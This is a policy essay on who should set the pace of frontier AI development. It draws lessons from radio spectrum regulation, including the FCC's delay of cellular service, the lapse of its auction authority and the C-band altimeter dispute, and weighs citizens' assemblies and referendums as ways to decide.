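Khan thought most of the $100 million a year in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would go to scarce experts and classified computing, since testing a model takes much less compute than training one. She also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors. Governments license outside inspectors when there is too much work for officials, but with only about five frontier developers, it might be quicker to hire the inspectors directly. Hiring would still be hard because most people who know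 how to test these models work for the companies that build them.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the bending of a regulator towards the interests of the firms it regulates, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

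Amodei's rules are less likely to shut out newcomers than their cost suggests. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company able to pay for frontier training can probably pay for an audit. A developer that wanted a regulator it could easily influence would also be unwise to ask for one that could halt its own training runs. The narrower problem Khan identified is that a start-up would face all the requirements at once when it entered the frontier group, so a badly placed threshold could discourage it from trying.

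Companies are more likely to capture the regulator through its tests. Khan pointed out that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements with the companies and rely partly on data they supply. Whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI decides in practice what counts as dangerous, and could later change the benchmark without anyone amending the law. She would accept technical help from companies but leave the final text to officials and publish the methods. She also wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for staff who move between companies and government.

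Auditors pose a similar problem, because a company can choose a lenient one. To prevent this, Anthropic proposed in June a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. The FAA's history suggests that choosing auditors well would not be enough. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. A congressional inquiry later blamed excessive delegation, among other failures.

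Some supporters of regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. These concerns don't make a waiting period a bad idea, but they do mean that Congress should get its estimate of the right length from someone whose company would not be subject to it.

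### Independent like a central bank?

An independent AI agency that changed a waiting period or a compute share would be applying one number to everybody, as a central bank does when it sets interest rates. But central bankers have an agreed target, usually inflation of about 2 per cent, and statisticians outside the bank publish the figures every month. The AI agency would have no agreed target, and companies would supply much of its data.

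The other job is supervising individual banks, often with examiners on site, and this is Amodei's model for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. The objection applies to the voluntary monitoring Amodei proposed in September, but less to the November plan, which would give the government power to block training.

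Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve's examiners, about three times the average for similar banks. An embedded evaluator who reports a serious fault needs an official who is required to respond by a fixed date.

American law makes independence hard to guarantee. Congress traditionally protected members of regulatory commissions by letting a president dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (May 2025), the Supreme Court let Trump keep two dismissed members of independent boards out of office while their cases continued. In September 2025 it did the same with Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent that supports such protection. The justices suggested in *Wilcox* that the Federal Reserve was a special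 case because of its history and structure. A new AI commission would have no such history, so Congress could not safely rely on protection from dismissal to keep it independent. CAISI has even less protection because it is part of a department whose head the president can dismiss at will.

Other rulings affect how much the agency could decide. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance, and slowing AI would surely be one. After *Loper Bright*, judges would also decide for themselves what any unclear part of the statute means. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let the Federal Communications Commission keep setting the charges that fund a telephone subsidy, because Congress had given it enough guidance on purpose and limits. An AI statute that let an agency adjust a waiting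 period between, say, 60 and 270 days to give safety work time to catch up would have a good chance of surviving under these cases. A general instruction to keep AI development at a safe speed would be much easier to attack.

So a narrow range and a published formula may have to provide some of the protection from political pressure that secure tenure gives a central bank. A president could still appoint loyal officials, but they could not exempt one company from a number that applied to all of them without breaking the law in a way that its rivals would notice. However, the agency could not go beyond the range in a crisis unless Congress had given it a separate emergency power.

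### Regulating the company, or leaving it to private bodies

Most AI laws apply to a model once its training has used a certain amount of compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead, once its annual spending on AI research passes a figure such as $1 billion. An entity-based law can cover security, internal use and research practices that rules for individual models miss, and it doesn't go out of date whenever a new method makes training cheaper. The compute shares and the nine-month rule already work this way, because they limit what a company does across all its projects. A small firm that reached the frontier while spending less than the threshold would not be covered, so the agency would need a way to add companies whose models scored unusually well.

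In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, and competition would reward those that found cheaper and better methods. Amodei's June essay allowed for this approach to testing. It would be a strange way to set the pace of development, though, because companies would leave a regulator that made them wait 90 days for one that required only 30. The government would have to set the waiting period itself and leave the private regulators to check compliance.

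Ball's own *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that companies that choose to join a licensed private regulator gain protection from some lawsuits. Amodei rejects this arrangement. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that complying with AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone would not ensure safety.

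Liability is also Sacks's preferred tool, and its advantage is that no agency has to predict which model is dangerous. Companies would slow down where they expected to pay for harm. But they would expect to pay only what they could afford, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company and leave most victims uncompensated. Courts also act after the damage, sometimes years later, and by then the developer might have trained several more generations of models.

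OpenAI's leaders called in November for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. As Parekh notes, they specified no role for government and no means of enforcement. Companies could agree on such limits faster than any legislature could pass them. But rivals that jointly hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and any one of them could leave the agreement when it fell behind. Both problems would be smaller if a statute authorised the agreement and a public agency enforced it.

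## What does radio spectrum policy show about regulators and speed?

The United States has had a standing regulator for radio, a fast-changing technology, since Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the Communications Act of 1934. The act let the FCC decide who may use the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and radar. Signals on the same frequency in the same area can drown each other out, so a new kind of radio service often needs frequencies that someone else already holds. The FCC can delay a technology for years by refusing it frequencies or by failing to decide.

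Congress told the commission to act as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" requires and left the engineering to specialists. The Supreme Court upheld that standard in 1943. Judges today expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions of vast importance, so they might be less willing to uphold an equally broad mandate for an AI agency.

### From a treaty to a licence

Some of the FCC's choices depend on international agreements. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains a treaty that allocates each band of frequencies to particular uses, such as mobile phones or weather satellites. Governments revise the treaty at conferences every three to four years, and each conference proposes the agenda for the next. National regulators then fit their own allocations to the international ones. In the United States, the FCC does this for companies, states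 and cities, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. The FCC then writes technical rules and issues licences.

A country can act before the ITU conference does, at some risk. In 2019 the FCC auctioned frequencies around 24 gigahertz for 5G phone networks. NASA and the government's weather agency objected that 5G signals could disturb satellite measurements of water vapour, which are made in a neighbouring band. Later that year the conference adopted stricter interference limits than the FCC's, and SpaceNews reported in July 2021 that the FCC was still evaluating them.

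This timetable would be far too slow for limits on individual AI models. If the doubling time METR has measured since 2023 held for three years, the length of software tasks AI can manage would grow more than 300-fold between one conference and the next.

### Fifteen years to a mobile phone

Early mobile telephones used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, and each channel could carry only one call at a time. As late as 1976, the Bell System's network in New York could serve 545 subscribers. A cellular network divides the city into small areas with weak transmitters, so that callers a few miles apart can use the same channel. A computer passes each call from one transmitter to the next as the caller moves.

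AT&T wanted to start developing a cellular phone system in 1947, but the FCC preferred services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury", according to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, by Thomas Hazlett, a former FCC chief economist. AT&T asked again in 1958. On 17 July 1968 the commission opened an inquiry into moving some little-used television channels to mobile radio, then repeatedly changed its mind.

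| FCC order | Spectrum for cellular, in megahertz (MHz) | Who could run a network |
|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | 64 | AT&T, in practice |
| 1974 | 40 | One telephone company in each area |
| March 1975 | 40 | One qualified carrier of any kind in each area |
| March 1982 | 40, in two halves | A telephone company and a competitor in each area |

Every version of the cellular plan took something from some group. Broadcasters fought to keep their unused channels. Small radio-telephone firms feared that AT&T would put them out of business and challenged the 1975 order in court. Motorola, which sold radios to those firms, disagreed with AT&T over the technical design. *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study Davis wrote with help from AT&T's cellular engineers, describes how opponents also slowed the trials. AT&T applied to test a system in Chicago in July 1975, got permission in March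 1977 and began the market trial in January 1979.

Commercial cellular service started in Chicago on 13 October 1983, just over 15 years after the FCC opened its inquiry. Japan and the Nordic countries already had working networks. Choosing the other operators took even longer. The FCC had planned to compare detailed engineering proposals, but it received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets alone. It switched to lotteries, and more than 90,000 applicants entered for the smaller markets, many with no interest in running a phone company.

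Several rivals could each delay the FCC, but no single industry controlled it, so this was not quite regulatory capture. Hazlett doesn't blame lazy or incompetent officials either. Better advice from industry might not have helped much, since in 1980 the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect 900,000 American cellphones by 2000, and there were more than 109 million.

The FCC can move quickly when nobody loses. In March 2020, as people began working from home, it let T-Mobile use other companies' idle frequencies for 60 days, with the owners' consent. An AI agency would seldom face decisions where nobody loses. A waiting period would apply to every frontier company, but the one that had just trained the best model would lose the most and would have a strong reason to ask for another hearing.

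### What the delay cost

In 1991, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley made the first well-known estimate of what the FCC's licensing delay cost consumers. They reasoned that if the FCC had gone straight from its 1970 order to licensing, companies could have had licences by 1972 and networks running in 1973. They put the cost of the ten-year delay at $86 billion, or about 2 per cent of US economic output in 1983, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000).

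*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) explains more fully how to calculate such a figure. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. A service that the regulator keeps off the market produces none, however much people want it.

Hausman collected prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest American cellular markets between 1989 and 1993. He estimated that a 1 per cent higher price reduced subscriptions by about 0.51 per cent. He used that figure to draw a straight demand line up to the price at which nobody would subscribe. The consumer surplus is the triangle between this line and the actual price, and its area equals annual spending divided by twice 0.51. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so the surplus was also about $24 billion. A curved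 demand line, which allows for some people who would pay a great deal, gave $49.8 billion.

He then estimated what Americans lost in 1983 alone because cellular service had not started ten years earlier. Assuming 1994 prices and demand, the loss was $49.8 billion. With prices 50 per cent higher it was $33.5 billion, and with demand halved as well it was $16.7 billion, all in 1994 dollars. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

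Two economists published comments alongside the paper. Ariel Pakes distrusted the statistical model but found the lower estimates believable. He also criticized Hausman for not asking whether the delay had any benefits. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, suggested that one benefit was a second cellular company in each city, since the 1974 and 1975 plans allowed only one and the 1982 plan allowed two. He also thought the price difference Hausman assumed was far too small. Handsets cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991, and a 1973 version would presumably have been more expensive and worse.

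Rosston's objections make the $100 billion total hard to rely on, though a loss in the tens of billions still seems likely. According to Hausman, the FCC never weighed consumers' losses against the harms it feared. Congress could require an AI agency to publish such a comparison whenever it lengthened a waiting period. Otherwise the agency would hear constantly from companies that lose by waiting and hardly at all from, say, patients whose treatment arrives later.

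### A power that ran out

Congress first let the FCC auction licences in 1993, partly because people who won licences in lotteries had been reselling them for windfall profits. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026) records that this power was due to expire in 1998 and that Congress extended it repeatedly, including by ten years in 2012. In late 2022 Congress passed four short extensions, two of them for a week each. The power lapsed for the first time on 9 March 2023.

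Both parties wanted to renew the authority to auction spectrum, but they disagreed about what else should go in the bill, including how much of a military radar band to open to phone companies. Auctions also raise so much money that members of Congress had plans for the proceeds, such as improving emergency call systems and replacing Chinese network equipment.

The lapse even held up licences that companies had already won. T-Mobile had bought frequencies in an auction that ended in August 2022, but the FCC concluded it could no longer issue the remaining licences. In a study commissioned by T-Mobile (Dano, 2023, *T-Mobile*), the consulting firm Brattle estimated that each further three months of delay destroyed $700 million to $750 million of value. Congress passed a special law to release the licences in December 2023, nine months after the lapse. By then, on Brattle's figures, the delay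 had cost about $2 billion.

A large tax and spending law restored the FCC's auction authority on 4 July 2025, after a lapse of nearly 28 months, and extended it until 30 September 2034. The law also reduced the FCC's discretion by ordering the commission and NTIA to find 800 MHz of spectrum for auction, setting deadlines, and putting two bands off limits. Congressional forecasters expect the sales to raise more than $85 billion, so the timetable for new wireless services now partly depends on the federal budget.

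An AI agency whose powers needed renewal could lose them as the FCC lost its auction authority, even if most members of Congress supported the agency. The FCC's lapse kept companies from getting new frequencies at auction, but if an AI agency lost its power to impose waiting periods, companies could go as fast as they liked. Opponents of the waiting periods would only have to block the renewal bill. An expiry date makes sense for a particular pause, but for the agency's basic power, lawmakers could require a review every few years and let the power continue unless Congress votes to end it.

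### Two agencies and an altimeter

In 2020 the FCC decided to sell part of the C-band, from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, for 5G. Verizon and AT&T together spent $68 billion, according to 9to5Mac. Aircraft radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground, use nearby frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. Pilots and automatic landing systems depend on them in poor visibility. The FCC thought the 220 MHz gap was enough, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) feared that some older altimeters would pick up the 5G signals.

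The FCC received an early warning in November 2019, when the chairman of the House transportation committee wrote to it. The FAA later sent a letter to NTIA, which is supposed to bring federal agencies' concerns to the FCC, but NTIA chose not to pass it on, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*. ITIF's *Filling Gaps in US Spectrum Allocation* (2023) found that the FAA and FCC had also failed to coordinate on when to share technical details of the altimeters and how much to share.

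The argument became a crisis only in late 2021, weeks before the companies planned to switch on their C-band networks. They postponed the launch twice and then agreed to keep some transmitters near airports switched off, as Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* describes. They held licences and had followed the FCC's rules, but they didn't want to be blamed for a crash. The limits lasted until July 2023, while airlines fitted filters or new altimeters.

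Wireless groups told Congress that the FAA's supporters had no empirical evidence of interference and had reopened the matter more than a year after the rules were public, according to Next TV's *Spectrum Groups*. The complaint about timing is fair, but each agency seems to have been applying its usual test. The FCC tends to ask whether a new service will cause harmful interference, while the FAA wants proof that an aircraft can land safely. With thin data, two competent agencies could reach opposite answers.

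AI policy may already have this problem, since Anthropic says CAISI and the Commerce Secretary disagreed about Fable 5's safeguards. An AI statute would need to name the official who settles such disagreements, set a deadline, and require agencies to raise objections before companies commit money.

The altimeter dispute could return because the 2025 law requires the FCC to auction at least 100 MHz between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz by July 2027. That would bring phone signals much closer to the frequencies altimeters use.

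### Where radio is a poor guide

Radio companies need permission before they can operate. The FCC took 13 years and eight months from opening its inquiry to issuing its final cellular order, and during that time it could keep commercial networks off the air without deciding anything. AI companies do not need a licence to train a model, so an agency that took as long to write its first rule would not slow them down.

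Spectrum rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules would be. Inspectors can trace a transmitter's signal with a directional antenna, and licence holders who suffer interference have a strong reason to complain. A training run is visible only from inside the company, so an AI regulator would need access to records and staff to monitor it.

The FCC also had more control over the use of cellular technology than over its invention. AT&T and Motorola kept improving their designs throughout the delay, and a Motorola executive made the first call from a handheld cellphone in 1973, ten years before customers could subscribe. A similar rule for AI would delay release but not development.

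Spectrum and AI differ most in the harm they can cause. Interference usually stops when someone turns the transmitter off, although the altimeter case shows that it might cause a crash first. Nobody can recall a stolen model, or be sure of switching off one that has escaped its developer's control. Hausman could estimate the cost of the cellular delay from phone bills, and he didn't have to weigh it against a possible disaster. The benefit of an AI pause would depend largely on the chance of a catastrophe it might prevent, and there are no market prices from which to estimate that chance.

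## What could a citizens' assembly decide?

A regulator weighing the risk of catastrophe against the benefit of earlier cures would need to know how much risk people will accept. A poll could measure this, but most respondents would have had little reason to study frontier AI. Members of a citizens' assembly, who are chosen by lot to resemble the population, study the subject by hearing evidence and deliberating before they make recommendations.

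### How an assembly works

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day citizens' assembly in November 2025 with 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to take part. The organisers then held a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would roughly match the region by age, sex, education and political views.

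On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard a lecture on how AI works and met two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts and began listing issues in small groups. On the third day, they cut eight clusters of issues to five. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted between competing versions and corrected the wording together on a large screen, ending with 20 proposals.

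Only 2.5 per cent of the people invited had volunteered. About 49 per cent of volunteers had a degree, against 44 per cent of all questionnaire respondents, and a smaller share placed themselves on the political right. The weighted lottery corrected some of these differences, but it could not correct for traits the questionnaire didn't cover, such as willingness to spend two weekends talking to strangers.

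Small groups can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 per cent of people wanted slower AI development, a random group of 40 would have a majority against it about 21 per cent of the time. With 150 members the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and with 500 to about 1 per cent. An assembly of 40 should therefore require much more than a bare majority to recommend anything about the pace of development.

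The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of such exercises. Its *Innovative public participation* counts 733 of them in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)*, the database includes only processes that a public authority commissioned and that gave randomly selected people at least one full day to deliberate. In the OECD's 2020 review, full citizens' assemblies averaged about 90 members and 19 days of meetings, spread over most of a year. Smaller citizens' panels averaged 34 members and four days over five weeks, so the Swiss assembly was closer to a panel. Česnulaitytė, writing in the same review, reported costs from €13,000 to €1.8 million.

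A deliberative poll uses similar methods to measure opinion rather than draft proposals. Participants rate a fixed list of proposals, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts, then rate the same proposals again. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries since James Fishkin of Stanford developed the method in the 1980s.

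### What organisers have asked about AI

| Process | Who took part | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford deliberative poll, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How should chatbots behave towards people? |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | What should the EU want from AI? |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 in Colorado | How should the law treat automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care? |
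| Stanford poll on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | What should agents do, and with what safeguards? |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 people | What should Switzerland do about AI? |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | More than 6,000 people in 70 countries | How do people use AI, and do they trust it? |
| Snohomish County assembly, Washington state | 40 people | How should the county government use AI? |

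No government or company appears to have asked a randomly chosen group how fast developers should build more capable AI. The Swiss members came closest to raising the question themselves, writing in their preamble that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They concluded that politicians should hurry, and did not ask developers to slow down. Members of a peace group, Project Save the World, discussed AI risk for five weeks in late 2025 and called a pause ideal but unrealistic, but they had volunteered rather than being chosen at random (Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026)).

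When the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project launched *Global Dialogues*, it named "how and when to release models" among the choices that need public input. But the main findings in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* concern trust, work and emotional dependence rather than the pace of development. For example, 55 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots, while about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Participants answered through an AI interface, so the dialogues were closer to a large, detailed survey than to an assembly.

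Whoever pays for a process usually chooses its question. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies joined the forum on AI agents, which asked how people wanted agents to behave. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to these uses if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* welcomes the findings but doesn't name any product that Meta changed because of them.

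Anthropic has used the results of a public consultation at least once. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, and the model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team with a few outside advisers wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist and leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, cites both episodes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* to argue that the company has shown the method works and lacks only the will to use it.

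Belgium's panel had government backing but finished too late to change the EU's AI Act. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the government, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, drew the 60 members from 16,000 invitations. They met over three weekends from February. The organiser says in Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that they wrote a vision of what was desirable rather than a list of recommendations. They presented it to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments had given the Act their final approval. Press Club Brussels noted that the panel gave more weight to AI's environmental effects and deepfakes than the Act did.

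### How opinions move

Ordinary polls suggest that Americans would vote for a slower pace. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and a regulator cannot tell from these answers what people would give up for a slowdown.

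Members of a citizens' assembly might not support a pause after learning more about AI. The Swiss members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with, and the shift was statistically significant. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that in Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, people who used AI and people who did not both moved towards each other's views.

The organisers may have influenced the Swiss result. An EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and the members later recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus, an open model that EPFL helped build. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may simply have liked what they heard. Still, nearly every expert on frontier AI has worked for a developer, depends on one for access, or campaigns against developers. An assembly on the pace of AI development would need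 people from opposing sides to choose the speakers and check the briefing papers.

Good arguments seem to help change minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups moved towards proposals that members had supported in discussion, and moved further when those members gave good reasons. New arguments had no such effect. Organisers also need to survey people who did not take part, to separate the effect of discussion from that of current news. Stanford did this in its Colorado poll, with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in the state (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

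### Ireland and France

Ireland's parliament approved a Citizens' Assembly in July 2016 and gave it abortion as its first subject. A Supreme Court judge chaired the 99 randomly chosen members, who spent five weekends on it between November 2016 and April 2017. In the final votes, 87 per cent opposed keeping the constitution's near-total ban in full, and 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, usually with a time limit. Many politicians had expected something more cautious. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban in a referendum.

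Opinion had been moving towards reform for years, so the assembly probably did not create the majority. It gave politicians who had avoided the subject a reason to act and a fairly specific proposal to defend. The process still took 22 months from the parliamentary resolution to the popular vote. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow more than 30-fold in that time.

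President Emmanuel Macron gave France's Citizens' Convention on Climate the much broader task of finding socially fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. He promised to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or regulators. The 150 members met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. The budget was about €5.4 million, three times the highest cost in the OECD's review.

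Macron immediately rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and ministers weakened or dropped many others. In December 2020 he said that a text was not "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. The French news site Reporterre calculated in early 2021 that the government had taken up about 10 per cent of the proposals unchanged. Members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their work. In July 2021 Parliament passed a climate law containing parts of their proposals.

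Ireland's assembly benefited from being asked about a single constitutional clause and from having a parliamentary committee waiting for its answer. France's assembly made 149 proposals, so ministers could accept the easy ones and still claim to have listened. A government that wanted an assembly to influence the pace of AI development would do better to ask one question and commit to a date for responding.

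In about two-thirds of the cases in the OECD's data, authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations, according to *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a practitioner's summary. But many of those cases were about local matters such as town planning, where ministers did not face opposition from some of the world's richest companies.

### Why should everyone else accept the result?

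Elected politicians kept the final say in both countries. Landemore would give randomly chosen citizens more authority. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that these citizens can represent the public as well as elected politicians do. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving, she argues, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. She argued earlier that a varied group tends to solve problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members notice different things.

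Landemore (2026) applied her view to the race between companies and countries in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat for days, but a hunter who fears that the others will leave grabs a hare instead. Everyone would prefer the stag, so the hunters need assurance about one another rather than force. Outside evaluators could report whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace, but rivals might not trust the reports because the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to serve as a witness that all sides could believe.

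A global assembly could credibly say what people want, but it could not detect whether a laboratory had secretly restarted a training run, so rivals would still need inspectors they trusted.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that randomly chosen bodies should not decide for everyone else, because other citizens would be deferring blindly to people they did not choose and cannot hold to account. The members resemble the public when they arrive, but their views change as they hear evidence that the public has not heard. A citizen reading the verdict cannot tell whether she would have ended up in the majority or the minority. Lafont would use assemblies to start a wider debate, for instance by showing that people change their minds once they learn more about an issue.

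People accept some decisions from strangers, such as jurors chosen by lot, who can send a defendant to prison, and unelected officials who certify aircraft. But jurors apply laws that a legislature wrote, and elected politicians can dismiss officials or change their powers. An assembly could have similar backing if a statute defined its task and let the legislature overrule it. Lafont's objection is hardest to answer when an assembly claims the right to bind everyone simply because a lottery chose its members.

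Belgium's German-speaking community already has an arrangement that partly meets her concern. Since 2019 its parliament has had a permanent council of citizens, chosen by lot, which sets subjects for citizens' assemblies. The parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal, but it doesn't have to accept them.

### Which questions suit an assembly?

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies should state a society's values and the risks it will accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and review afterwards whether officials kept to those limits. Xiyue argues that assemblies should not diagnose technical incidents, because that work calls for speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

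The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how that division could work. Forty citizens could not have decided over a weekend in June whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious. But part of the dispute was whether officials should block any model with a dangerous ability, or only one that adds to what attackers can already do. An assembly could have considered that choice months earlier, because the choice depends on how much caution people want and what they would give up for it. Afterwards, the assembly could also have judged whether 18 days without published reasons was acceptable.

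Acceptable risk is also a suitable subject, though it is hard to quantify. Someone would have to choose the figure for a risk ceiling like the AI Futures Project's 1 per cent a month, but an assembly's choice would achieve little while assessors cannot measure the risk that precisely. Members could more usefully say what evidence they would want before a company went further, or how long they would wait for a cure in exchange for better safeguards. They could also consider who should benefit, for example whether companies that keep their research computing should have to reserve some of it for medicine.

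A citizens' assembly may be best suited to deciding whether to resume development after a pause. It could hear from the scientists responsible for judging whether developers could proceed safely, then establish whether the public support required by the 2025 statement against superintelligence existed. A poll would be quicker, but most respondents would not know what had changed since the pause began.

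Delay would matter less than usual because domestic developers would already have stopped, though foreign rivals might be catching up. Belgium's panel took three months from its first meeting to its final presentation, not counting recruitment. A government could save time by choosing the members before any pause and convening them on the day it starts. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such bodies, argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with technological change. That seems plausible if a panel decides something every few months, but not if it has to decide on each new model.

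Landemore accepts that full assemblies may be too slow. In her August essay she proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. People would then deliberate online with one another, and national and global assemblies would revise the result if there was time. The chatbot stage is poorly suited to questions about pace, because the models summarising the answers would belong to the companies whose speed is in question. Landemore also warns that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity.

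An early verdict could also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s deciding that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Politicians might have cited that conclusion for years. A standing assembly whose members change regularly could revisit its advice. Data-Driven Innovation's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for one in Britain, which came from a one-day meeting of 99 people, many of them from government, finance and universities.

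## Could voters decide by referendum?

Most people never sit in a citizens' assembly, whereas a referendum gives every voter a say and can bind a government. But voters can only accept or reject a text somebody else wrote, often after hearing about it mainly from advertisements.

A government can call a referendum, as Ireland's did on abortion. In some places, citizens can write a proposal and force a vote on it by collecting enough signatures, a process called a citizens' initiative. Citizens may also be able to petition for a vote on a law the legislature has just passed, and block the law if they win. Some votes are only advisory, like the one Florida Keys residents held in 2016 on releasing genetically modified mosquitoes.

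The United States has no national referendum. Congress came fairly close to proposing one in January 1938, when the House voted 209 to 188 against taking up a constitutional amendment that would have required a popular vote before most declarations of war. But 21 states let citizens propose statutes, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. One of them is California, where most leading AI developers are based.

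### From first filing to legal effect

Someone who wants a new California law sends the text to the state's attorney general. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) sets out the next steps: 30 days of public comment, a cost estimate within 50 days of filing, and an official title and summary within another 15. Supporters then have up to 180 days to collect signatures, and a measure needed 546,651 to reach the 2026 ballot. The measure must qualify at least 131 days before a general election, which California holds only in November of even years. If voters approve it, the law takes effect five days after officials file the final count.

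Supporters who filed an initiative in December 2026 could finish collecting signatures by August 2027, but would normally wait until November 2028 for the vote. A governor could move the vote earlier by calling a special election.

The legislature can also move faster. In August 2025 it put Proposition 50, a new congressional map, on the ballot in less than a week, and voters approved it on 4 November. GovBuddy (2026) cites that vote as an example of how legislators can depart from the usual election timetable.

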